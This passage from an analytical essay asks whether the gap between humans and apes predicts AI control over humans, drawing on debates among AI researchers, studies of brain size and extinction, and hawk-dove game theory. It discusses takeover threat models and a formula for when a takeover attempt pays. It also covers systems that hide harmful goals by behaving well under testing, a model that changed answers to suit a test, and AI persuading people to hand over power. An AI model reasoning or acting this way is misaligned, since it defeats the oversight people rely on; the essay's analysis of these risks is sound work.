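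Ngo also doubts that developers will notice every simple improvement. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while everyone overlooks an idea, its eventual discovery could bring a larger jump. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and produce other abilities unintentionally. Ngo very roughly estimated a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes.

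Neither side was certain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He and Yudkowsky were arguing mainly about speed, while step 3 is about the final margin. Ngo observes that even Christiano's gradual path is much faster than most people expect.

If evolution never selected apes for science, as Christiano assumes, it hardly selected humans for it either. Yudkowsky finds it amazing that people can program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. Christiano's premise may therefore suggest that a system developers train for science from the beginning could do far better than people, even if it improves gradually.

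### A threshold crossed only once

Magnus Vinding thinks that the most important change since our common ancestor with chimpanzees cannot recur. That ancestor had no symbolic language and no technology that built on earlier technology. Humans now have a language that can describe the history of life and a great deal of such technology. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences. We can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a greater intelligence could improve the predictions only slightly, and it could not be the first to discover natural selection.

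Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and already know a lot about minds in general, so he expects them to understand much about minds far more capable than their own. The writer Ramez Naam makes the same point with the example of a computer the size of a solar system. We could not build one, but we can calculate limits on how much computing it could do.

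The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. On his view, another mind could be faster or have a better memory, but people can make up for such differences with computers. He therefore thinks no mind could surpass ours in the way ours surpasses that of chimpanzees, which he says cannot understand explanations at all.

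These arguments are stronger on whether people could understand an AI than on whether they could control it. A beginner knows the goal of the chess program Stockfish and could learn how it chooses its moves, but would still lose every game. Deutsch accepts that a mind could be faster than ours and have a better memory, and such a mind could have the same advantage outside chess. Vinding's examples also favour his case. Predictions of how planets move have little room to improve, but doctors still can't cure many cancers or stop people from ageing.

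Being able to understand something in principle also doesn't guarantee understanding it in time. In a 2017 reply to François Chollet, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from 1517. That person would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Deutsch could answer that someone from 1517 had a brain like ours and could learn the physics. This is true, but a person who has to learn new physics before recognising an opponent's move is at a great disadvantage.

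Yudkowsky had already raised a version of the threshold argument against his own view. Most of the difference between landing on the Moon and a chimpanzee fishing for termites with a stick might come from the number of humans and their ability to share knowledge, with better brains explaining little of it. If accumulating knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, minds above the human level would gain nothing from crossing it again.

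He replies that people may be only 1% of the way past it. They cannot copy an expert or transfer a complete skill from one head to another, as AI systems might. His imagined opponent answers that the first 1% could bring most of the benefit. Some arithmetic shows how, if a population's progress depends on the number of its members multiplied by the share of their knowledge that they pass on:

1,000 × 1% = 10, against 100 million × 0% = 0

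1,000 × 100% = 1,000, against 100 million × 1% = 1 million

A thousand individuals who share a little knowledge would outdo a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share everything they know would not outdo a hundred million who share a little. This is reassuring only while few individuals share everything. However, developers can make many copies of an AI system. Yudkowsky also asks why printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing if most of the benefit came with the first ability to share.

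Yudkowsky finds the idea of a threshold for general thought weaker. It borrows from the universality of Turing machines, a property Demis Hassabis also claimed for the brain. Someone who could never grasp linear algebra could still, with endless time and paper, follow written instructions that simulate von Neumann's brain. The paper would then contain an understanding of linear algebra that the person lacked. So minds that are universal in this sense can still differ enormously in what they can do. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed real thresholds, but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed them all. His doubt is reasonable, but it is a judgment about odds and doesn't show that another large threshold exists.

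### Would the argument have ruled out humans?

Chollet argued that if intelligence mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power and solve problems that no one else could. Mostly they don't, so he saw no reason to expect a superhuman AI to do so. In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky asks why the same argument would not have ruled out human achievements. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets either, so someone judging by them would have concluded that no primate could reach the Moon.

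He also explains why people vary so little compared with possible minds. If a new mental ability needs ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, the chance that one person has all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and that person's children would usually inherit only some of them. Selection therefore can't favour such an ability much until most of its parts are common. So Einstein would have had the same complex mental machinery as other people, perhaps slightly better tuned, and the range from an average person to Einstein is little evidence of what different machinery could do.

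Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It started with only the rules, played against itself, and within three days was far better than any human. No person working alone could have worked out centuries of Go strategy and then beaten the world's best players. So it can't be a general rule that the best humans mark the limit of what one mind can do.

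It is less clear what Go shows about other kinds of thinking, because Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and games that a computer can play by the million, whereas nobody can run a million trial versions of a war or a company. Asking why there should not be something above humans also has a limit as an argument, because the question would sound equally convincing at any level of intelligence. Even a being at the very top of what physics allows could look back at less capable minds and ask the same question about itself. The question does defeat a bad proof that superhuman AI is impossible, but showing that there is room above the human level requires evidence from particular tasks.

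### Headroom in chess

Vinding takes chess as his example because ratings allow a comparison. The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the weaker player's average score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference / 400))

Vinding argues that in chess the range of human ability is wide and there is little room for improvement above it. He puts an early beginner's rating at about 300, an expert's at 2,000 to 2,199, and Magnus Carlsen's best at 2,882, and he cites estimates of around 3,600 for the best possible machine. On these figures, Carlsen at his best would be more than 2,500 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the best possible machine. Computers also needed more than four decades, and a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion,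 Garry Kasparov.

But a gap that is small compared with the human range can still decide almost every game. A gap of 700 rating points gives Carlsen an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 1.7%. In a match of 100 games, he would get fewer than two points, perhaps from three draws and 97 defeats. A beginner playing Carlsen faces a much larger gap and would score about one point in three million games, but in practice the beginner and Carlsen would both lose nearly every time.

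The ceiling of 3,600 also looks too low. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, a forum post, puts the best engines at about 3,700 and the best human at 2,837, which would give the human an expected score of 0.7%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because engines get their ratings mainly from games against other engines. Most experts also think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a perfect player could rarely beat a nearly perfect one. Its rating would stay close to its rivals' even if it understood the game far better.

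The headroom above human ability varies by task, so a single game can't show how much there is in general. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people, while nobody can beat chance at guessing fair coin flips. A writer at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, asks whether Stockfish would crush Carlsen because computers are very good at chess or because people are bad at it. Our ancestors never needed to search through millions of positions, so chess may overstate the advantage machines could have at tasks that human brains evolved to do. But chess also limits how much extra skill can achieve, because every game has to end in a win, a draw or a loss, whereas scientists and businesses can keep finding new things to do.

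Many tests can't measure how much room there is above the human level. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that when the best people and an AI both get every question right, their scores don't measure how far ahead the AI is. Open problems avoid this limitation because no human has solved them yet.

### Headroom in mathematics

Katja Grace has pointed out that slightly exceeding the best human on a problem can mean exceeding all of humanity, if a group can do little better than its best member. Suppose the best mathematician can solve problems up to a difficulty of 100 and a machine can solve them up to 105. The machine alone can solve the problems in between, though it is only 5% ahead. Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online.

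If a machine solves a problem that people could not, there was room to improve on human ability, but the solution does not show how much. The machine may have succeeded partly because people had given the problem little attention, since many problems have few human specialists and a model can try thousands at once. That explanation is weaker for famous problems on which very able people have spent years.

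There is probably also a limit to how far an AI could surpass people in mathematics. For example, splitting a network in two so as to cut as many links as possible is an NP-hard problem. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. If they are right, no algorithm can quickly find the best split in every case, however intelligent its designer. An AI could still beat people on the cases that come up in practice.

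Mathematics is also a poor guide to power over the world, because a mathematician needs little besides time to think. A proof needs no factory or permit, and no opponent can interfere with it once it is correct. In 2013, Yudkowsky contrasted mathematicians with physicists, who have to wait for particle accelerators, and with astronomers, who might still be limited by telescope time even if they thought twice as fast. In his exchange with Christiano, he observed that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic.

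Yudkowsky doesn't expect such delays to protect people for long. People have had little reason to build laboratory equipment that works much faster than they can think, but a faster thinker would have a strong reason to build it. Until it had done so, it would still depend on laboratories and factories that people run.

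## Do more intelligent species control less intelligent ones?

Step 4 of the ape comparison is the claim that superior ability leads to control. Humans and apes fit this claim, but they are only one pair of species, and a general rule should hold for other pairs too.

One species can displace another without ranking above it or controlling it, as grey squirrels from North America have done to Britain's native red squirrels in most of England and Wales.

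The squirrels seem to support step 4, but this one pair of species can't show how much problem-solving contributed to the greys' success. In 2018, Pizza Ka Yee Chow, Peter Lurz and Stephen Lea reported that more of the greys than the reds solved the harder of two food puzzles. However, greys also carry a virus that kills reds but hardly affects greys, and they get more nutrition from acorns.

### One species, counted many times

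Humans decide what happens to gorillas, tigers, elephants and thousands of other species. These cases together provide little more evidence for step 4 than a single case would, because humans are the controlling species in all of them. If hands, language or large cooperating groups explain human control over one species, they probably explain it over the others too.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks at pairs of species that don't include humans. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and are presumably cleverer, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't reshape the land for their own purposes. The author, who claims no expertise, knows of no pattern in which the cleverest animal in a region controls the local ecosystem or is safe from the others. Humans would then be an exception, different in kind from other animals. Another such difference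 might separate AI from humans, but the author has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that one does.

Grace similarly objects that elephants "have not in any sense won over gnats". This is a weaker test than the leopard and the chimpanzee, because a leopard wants to eat the chimpanzee, while elephants and gnats want few of the same things. Grace also doubts that elephants control their environment more than gnats do. Elephants can turn woodland into grassland by pushing over trees, but they can do this because they are heavy. Beavers have far smaller brains than chimpanzees, yet they flood whole valleys.

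Grace finds the same weak link between intelligence and power among people. Someone with an IQ of 130, higher than that of about 98% of people, earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than the people they represent, and Mensa, the high-IQ society, has no major influence on the world. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power. Grace knows of no reason to think that greater intelligence must eventually outweigh them all.

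Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that people vary little compared with possible minds, and this applies here too. Grace thinks the range of human ability is often wide, as it is in chess. But being good at chess doesn't make someone good at gaining power. Even a weak player also shares a society's language, tools and laws with the champion, while a chimpanzee shares none of these with a human.

Several commenters on the LessWrong post defend the ape comparison by proposing a threshold. One suggests that intelligence does little for an animal until it can make weapons better than other animals' natural ones, and that a bow and arrow is enough. Another thinks shelter and stored food came first. Chimpanzees are below both thresholds, so their trouble with leopards is unsurprising. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that every increase in intelligence brings more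 control. It also makes most animal pairs irrelevant to AI, because humans and advanced AI systems would both be above the threshold.

The closest thing to a second pair above it is modern humans and Neanderthals. Neanderthals made spears and hunted large animals, but they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. Some researchers attribute this to modern humans' mental abilities or wider social networks. Others point out that Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, which could have died out from a slightly lower birth rate or bad luck. The two groups also interbred, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. The outcome would fit step 4 if modern humans were more intelligent, but nobody can test Neanderthals' intelligence, and inferring that it was lower from their extinction would be circular.

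### Larger brains in new places

People have long released animals outside their native ranges, often for hunting or farming. Some of the new populations lasted and others died out, which gives biologists who study invasive species hundreds of cases to compare. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) compiled records of these releases from around the world in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*. They left out releases from the previous 20 years because it was too early to know whether those populations would last.

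Of 446 introductions, 343 (77%) succeeded. Neither body size nor absolute brain size made a detectable difference. But species whose brains were large for their body size, compared with other members of their order (a broad group such as primates or carnivores), succeeded more often. Releasing more animals and being able to use more kinds of habitat also helped, but the link with relative brain size held after Sol and colleagues accounted for both.

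The size of the effect was 1.94, with a standard error of 0.64. To turn this into a change in the odds, one multiplies it by the logarithm of how much larger the brain is than expected, and raises e to that power. For a brain twice the expected size:

with base-10 logarithms: e^(1.94 × 0.301) ≈ 1.8 times the odds

with natural logarithms: e^(1.94 × 0.693) ≈ 3.8 times the odds

An average chance of 77% would therefore rise to about 86% on the first reading, or 93% on the second. Given the standard error, the true effect could be only a third as big. Also, few mammals have brains twice the size expected for their order.

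It is also uncertain whether intelligence explains the result. Absolute brain size better predicted self-control in MacLean and colleagues' tests, but relative brain size better predicted how introduced mammals fared. Animals with large brains for their size may also have better senses, longer lives or some other advantage that a problem-solving test would not measure.

Evidence from other animals is mixed. Researchers had already found the same pattern in birds, first in New Zealand and then worldwide: introduced species with larger brains did better. *Smart Moves* reports it for amphibians and reptiles in six of seven world regions. In Australasia, species with smaller brains did better, perhaps because food there is scarce and a brain uses a lot of energy. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that in John Drake's study of 39 species of introduced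 fish, the number of young and the parents' investment in them affected success, but brain size did not. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of animal behaviour on islands, lists a comparison of 40 species of crow and raven in which brain size did not predict the ability to colonise islands.

A relatively large brain probably helps many land animals survive somewhere new, but survival is much less than control over other species. Sol and colleagues counted an introduction as a success if the population persisted, whatever its effect on the species already there, and people had brought the animals across the sea.

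### Larger brains and extinction

If intelligence gave a species control over its surroundings, it should at least protect the species from extinction. It may have done so for most of the history of carnivores. According to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, Eric Abelson studied carnivore extinctions over the past 40 million years and found that, for most species, doubling brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time. It made little difference for the largest tenth of species.

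A later wave of extinctions took many of the world's largest land mammals. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 50 mammal species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 living ones. Brains don't fossilise, so they measured the space inside the skull. How much larger the survivors' brains were depends on the comparison:

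| Comparison between living and extinct species of the same body size | Living species' brains larger by |
|---|---|
| All species together | 83% |
| Allowing for differences between orders | 53% |
| Allowing for the whole family tree | 14% |

Most of the raw difference is therefore between broad groups of mammals rather than between close relatives. Species in the order that contains sloths and anteaters have small brains, and nearly all the large ones went extinct. The largest extinct species from this order in the study weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while the largest living one, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kilograms. Body size also predicted extinction much better than brain size did. A model using body size and ancestry explained 81% of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised this to 84%.

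Researchers disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed to these losses, in Australia and elsewhere. The losses were heaviest where animals had no experience of people. The cause is clearer in New Zealand, because people arrived there only about 700 years ago, long after the last ice age. All nine species of moa, large flightless birds, were extinct within about two centuries of their arrival. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that grew to about eight metres, died out 27 years after Europeans first described it in 1741.

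In these cases, humans were more intelligent than the animals they wiped out, as step 4 predicts. Yet the hunters gained nothing from the extinctions and would have eaten better if some of the animals had survived. They were able to destroy a species but not organised enough to decide whether to do so, so this was displacement rather than full control. A government that can enforce a hunting ban in a gorilla reserve has much more control than these hunters had.

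Abelson found in 2016 that living mammal species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to be endangered, especially if they were small-bodied, according to Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) used data on 474 species to work out why in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. Larger brains take longer to grow, so these animals have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. Their populations therefore recover slowly when people kill many of them.

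Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues estimated how much a hidden score for extinction risk changes when the logarithm of each trait goes up by one, with the others held constant:

| Trait | Change in risk score | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of pregnancy | +0.49 | 0.08 to 1.05 |
| Age at weaning | +0.51 | 0.16 to 0.81 |
| Population density | −0.57 | −0.92 to −0.28 |
| Brain mass | +0.41 | −1.07 to 2.11 |

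The interval for brain mass includes zero, so there is no clear sign that a large brain itself harms or helps a species after accounting for slow reproduction. Slow reproduction clearly raised the risk among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, but it had no clear effect in a small sample of 40 species threatened by habitat loss alone. In primates, larger brains were associated with higher risk even after accounting for reproduction and population density.

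This seems to conflict with the ice-age study, in which larger-brained species were more likely to survive, but the two studies cover different animals and dangers. A mammal that quickly learned to avoid people with spears might have saved itself, but learning is of little use to one whose forest has become a field. The 2016 study's author told ScienceAlert that "there is no cognitive solution" for mammals in a forest that people are bulldozing. Chimpanzees and gorillas are among the most intelligent animals, but this has not protected them from humans, who are far more intelligent. If the comparison with AI holds, being second in intelligence would not protect humans either.

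### Extinctions that took little intelligence

The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Guam's forest birds had evolved without a predator that climbs trees at night, and within a few decades the snake had wiped out most of the native species on the island. These included the Mariana crow, which now lives in the wild only on the nearby island of Rota. Crows do as well as apes on some intelligence tests, but their intelligence did little to protect them from a snake that took eggs and chicks from the nest.

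The snake displaced the birds without controlling the island, and people don't fully control the snake either. To poison the snakes, American authorities have dropped dead mice containing paracetamol from helicopters over the forest, but after decades of effort Guam still has a great many brown tree snakes. Even a very large advantage in intelligence doesn't always let one species control another that is small, numerous and hard to find.

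The McGill University neuroscientist Richards, the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas and their colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that intelligence does not decide which species die out. Their example is the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants spread quickly over the land and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

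According to Richards and his colleagues, one species drives another extinct in three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting or consuming too much of it, or by changing its climate or habitat. None of these is a battle for supremacy. When biologists speak of dominance, they usually mean dominance among members of the same species, while different species depend on one another without any ranking from top to bottom. The team also writes that humans have wiped out less intelligent species, but that it knows of no other species that has done so.

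More intelligent species have probably displaced less intelligent ones in some cases. In 1918, ship rats from a stranded steamer came ashore on Lord Howe Island, off Australia, and several native birds soon died out, along with some insects and other invertebrates found nowhere else. Rats are almost certainly more intelligent than insects. Dembitzer and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that dingoes drove the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, from mainland Australia partly because dingoes have larger brains. But both rats and dingoes travelled with people, and rats also outbreed most of the animals they displace, so neither case isolates the effect of intelligence.

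Defenders of the ape comparison can accept nearly all of this. The plants and the snake show that a species doesn't need intelligence to wipe out another, and that a modest advantage in intelligence offers little protection. They don't show whether a very large advantage is enough to gain control, which is what step 4 requires. Poison, teeth and fast breeding have mostly mattered more than intelligence over the history of life, but the past 100,000 years have been different, and no earlier species was as far ahead of the rest as humans are.

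Dependence between species is also limited reassurance, because it protects a weaker species only if the stronger one depends on that species in particular. Humans can't live without crops, the insects that pollinate them and the bacteria that help digest food, but they can live without gorillas. Richards and colleagues think AI does depend on humans in particular. *How AI systems differ from a rival species* covers that separate argument.

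### Rank and the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun holds that the argument confuses intelligence with dominance. In a social media post, he wrote that humans will still be the "apex species" when AI is more intelligent, because the apex species is the one that sets the agenda. He argued that evolution gave some members of hierarchical social species a drive to dominate others, and that this drive has nothing to do with intelligence. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it, but orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, do not. He also argued that a politician's staff may be smarter than the politician, yet most of them don't want the politician's job. LeCun expects engineers to design AI to be like those staff.

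Hens have pecking orders and so do some wasps, so competing for rank takes little intelligence. In many macaque and baboon species, a daughter ranks just below her mother, regardless of her intelligence. Low rank can also keep an animal from showing what it has learned. In a study reported in 1999, Christine Drea and Kim Wallen taught rhesus monkeys which colour of box contained peanuts. Low-ranking monkeys chose as if they had learned nothing when high-ranking monkeys were nearby, but did just as well as the others when tested separately.

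LeCun's account of orangutans is not quite right. Adult males are mostly solitary, but they compete for dominance and sometimes injure each other in fights over females. Wanting a higher rank is not a sign of intelligence, but intelligence can help an animal achieve it. In the 1960s, Jane Goodall watched a low-ranking chimpanzee named Mike become the top male in his group by banging empty kerosene cans together as he charged at his rivals. The cans frightened them, and no other chimpanzee had thought of using them that way.

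LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone would not make an AI system want to dominate people. But the people who displaced gorillas from their forests did not want to dominate them either. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, miners dig for coltan, an ore of a metal used in phones, in forests where gorillas live, and some have hunted the gorillas for food. The miners want to make a living, and their distant customers want phones. An AI system with no drive to dominate could displace people in the same way.

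LeCun could answer that an AI system designed to be like a loyal member of staff would never pursue a harmful objective against its employer's wishes. This would solve the problem if engineers can do it. But the reassurance then comes from their skill at giving AI the right objectives, which is the very thing Stuart Russell doubts, rather than from the difference between AI and primates. (Whether a less capable party can go on directing a more capable one is also a subject for *How AI systems differ from a rival species*.)

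### When fighting does not pay

Even when two parties want the same thing, one need not eliminate the other. A stag, for example, often gives way to a rival without a fight. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a model, now known as the hawk-dove game, to explain why animals often hold back from fighting. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses the model to argue that chess is a poor guide to conflict, because most real contests are repeated and can leave both sides worse off.

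Suppose that two animals want a resource that would let either have 2 more offspring, and that a serious injury would mean 4 fewer. A "hawk" always fights until it wins or gets hurt. A "dove" retreats if the other attacks, and otherwise shares. When two equally strong hawks fight, each has a half chance of gaining 2 offspring and a half chance of losing 4, an average loss of 1.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
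|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, the average results are:

hawk: −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

dove: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

Hawks and doves have equal average payoffs when half the animals are hawks. If 60% are hawks, hawks average 0.2 and doves 0.4, so doves leave more offspring and the share of hawks falls. If only 40% are hawks, hawks average 0.8 and doves 0.6, so the share of hawks rises. The population therefore settles at half hawks and half doves. In general, the share of hawks settles at the value of the resource divided by the harm from injury, as long as the harm is greater than the value.

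The commenter adds that the less clever side can win this kind of contest. For example, suppose two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, a cleverer driver who would rather lose than crash will swerve, and being able to think of more options doesn't help.

The hawk-dove model shows that conflict doesn't have to end in elimination, but its hawks and doves belong to one species and are equally strong. If one side is stronger and wins a fight with probability q, its average payoff from fighting is 2q − 4(1 − q), or 6q − 4. The weaker side's average payoff is 2 − 6q.

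| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's average from a fight | Weaker side's average from a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −1 |
| 67% | 0 | −2 |
| 90% | 1.4 | −3.4 |
| 99% | 1.94 | −3.94 |

Once the stronger side wins more than two-thirds of fights, it does better by being a hawk whatever the other does. The weaker side then does best by retreating every time, which leaves it with nothing. Neither is injured, and an observer might see no conflict. A stag that retreats once can look for another mate, but a species that always retreats from the only forest it can live in goes extinct.

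In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel helps the weaker side only if a crash would hurt the other driver, so a cyclist can't win against a lorry. Leopards and chimpanzees can hurt each other badly enough to make both cautious. A gorilla can kill a miner, but it can do almost nothing to reduce the demand for phones that drives the mining.

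## How AI systems differ from a rival species

People decide what AI systems learn from, test them before release and pay for their electricity. Gorillas did not choose which early humans would have children, and they could not have stopped human evolution. By Hesse's standard, the ape comparison fails if the link between ability and control depends on this difference. Other differences, such as the ease of copying a machine, would make AI a more formidable rival than any animal.

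### Design and foresight

Developers train a model by adjusting the billions of numbers in its network until it behaves roughly as they want, and they release only versions that test well. Grace suspects that this could give AI systems values close enough to human ones. Image models trained on photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory might. Similarly, a system that learned human values from many examples might make fewer mistakes than someone trying to write them down. People also disagree about what matters, so a small mismatch between an AI system's values and human ones need not be a disaster.

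Human evolution shows that a process can select for one result over millions of years and still produce creatures that pursue something else once they are clever enough. Natural selection made sex pleasurable, which led to children, and people then invented contraception. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), gives this example while explaining a worry he mostly doesn't share. He argues that parents have no access to the programming of a teenager's brain, whereas programmers could rewrite the faulty lines of an AI system's code. That was a reasonable hope in 2016, but a language model's goals, if it has any, are somewhere in the numbers set during its training, not in lines of code that someone could find and rewrite. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls such systems "huge incomprehensible mudballs". Another replies that researchers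 can still learn something from the numbers, and can test how a model would act by describing a situation in a prompt.

Agar mainly argues that people will get many chances to correct their mistakes. He accepts that people probably could not stop a superintelligence set on destroying them, but denies that AI research is likely to produce one. In animals, thinking evolved together with acting, since detecting sugar is useless to an animal that cannot reach it. Computers have no such history, so he expects their ability to act in the world to arrive slowly. Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch but not plan a trip there. On this view, the first machines with harmful goals will be clumsy. If a cleaning robot starts ramming people, its makers will notice and fix it.

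AI agents have become much less clumsy since 2016, and they improved in stages, as Agar expected. But the corrections may select for systems that behave well in tests, including some with harmful goals. Suppose that of 100 candidate systems, 60 have harmful goals and show them, 10 have harmful goals but behave well whenever someone tests them, and 30 have goals that people would welcome. Testing removes the 60, which is well worth doing because it cuts the share with harmful goals from 70% to 25%. But the 10 harmful systems that remain all pass the tests, so repeating the tests won't remove them. These numbers are invented, but at least one model has already changed its answers to suit a test.

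Unlike gorillas, people can also use their rival's abilities, for example by having AI tools warn them of danger. Grace observes that advanced AI systems will compete with people who have AI tools, so the gap may be smaller than a comparison with unaided humans suggests. This advantage depends on the tools being trustworthy, which is less certain if the tool and the system it monitors are versions of the same model.

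### Electricity, chips and legal standing

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their colleagues deny that intelligence decides which species die out. They argue that AI and humans resemble two species that need each other. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and keep power stations running. An AI system that wiped out humans would soon stop working unless robots could already do all of that work.

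Grace points out that people may also refuse AI systems wages, legal rights and trust. An employer, for instance, might prefer a slightly less capable worker whose motives are easier to understand. But Grace also imagines very persuasive AI systems convincing people that AI systems are an oppressed minority, so that some people willingly hand them power. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and typographer, similarly argues in his essay *Domination* that for a system that needs a working power grid, the simplest option would be to use people, because they are plentiful and easy to manipulate.

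Being needed protects a species from extinction better than it protects its freedom. Humans depend heavily on cattle and keep more than a billion of them, but cattle have almost no control over where they live or when they die. AI's dependence on people is therefore a strong reason to doubt a sudden human extinction in the near future, while machines still can't run mines and factories. It is a weaker reason to doubt a gradual loss of control, in which people keep the machines running but no longer decide what they are used for.

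### Goals without evolved drives

AI systems have no ancestors that survived by fleeing predators or climbing a hierarchy, so LeCun expects them to have no wish to dominate. But the miners who displaced gorillas did so without wishing to dominate them. A machine can likewise have a reason to stay switched on without a survival instinct. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way.

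The same reasoning applies to energy, money and other resources that help with almost any goal. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want, since cubes can be red, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

She doubts that this reasoning makes most goals dangerous. Controlling the universe might help someone find romance, but it would be a ridiculously expensive way to go about it. Her objection can be put as a condition. Let *u* be what a system achieves by ordinary means, *v* what it would achieve after a successful takeover, and *q* the chance that a takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt achieves nothing, trying is worthwhile only when:

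q > u / v

A system whose goal is to book a hotel might have a 99% chance of achieving it by ordinary means, so it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is higher than that. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might make, by ordinary means, only a billionth of what it could with the whole planet's resources, so a two-in-a-billion chance of success would be enough to justify an attempt. The danger therefore comes mainly from goals that can never be fully achieved, especially long-term ones. Grace's example of a safe goal is winning the timed chess game in progress, since a player who stops to gather resources will run out of time.

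Grace also thinks that many useful systems won't pursue any goal so consistently. A robot could keep a house tidy through thousands of simple reflexes, without ever looking for new ways to tidy it. Companies have a reason to prefer such systems if single-minded ones cause expensive damage. But they also want agents that can find unexpected solutions during long projects, and it isn't clear which preference will be stronger.

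### Copying, speed and shared learning

Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out, while copying an AI system takes perhaps seconds or minutes. The supply of chips, which people own, limits the number of copies. Within that limit, a company that has one expert AI system can have a thousand almost immediately.

A thousand copies are worth less than a thousand different experts when they all judge the same question, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges correlate at r, their average opinion is as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

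n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 950 copies, the results are:

r = 0: 950 judges

r = 0.1: about 10 judges

r = 0.5: about 2 judges

Copying therefore adds much more to work that people can divide up, such as searching a library, than to judgment.

Copies of an AI system may also cooperate better than animals do. Members of one species compete for food and mates, but another commenter imagines copies that share the same goals and update each other's memory. Agar instead expects a variety of AI systems that restrain harmful ones, as human communities restrain violent members. This restraint would be stronger if many companies built different models than if most agents were copies of two or three models.

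One commenter illustrates the effect of speed by imagining a person who wakes for only one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual. The difference is only about 30 times, but after a few waking days the sleeper would be overwhelmed by what had changed. Developers who improve one model can also give the improvement to every copy, whereas a surgeon has to teach each student separately. For now, this sharing depends largely on the developers, because models learn much more in training than from experience afterwards.

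AI also changes much faster than animals evolve. Human ancestors' brains grew over millions of years. GPT-2, a leading language model in 2019, often wrote stories that became incoherent within a page, but by 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. The ice-age extinctions suggest why this speed matters. Large mammals fared better in Africa than in Australia or the Americas, and a common explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside humans and had time to become wary of them. People can adapt much faster than animals because they can change their laws and habits within a generation, but AI may change even faster.

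### A search with 950 agents

A September 2026 case illustrates copying and speed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's agents had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

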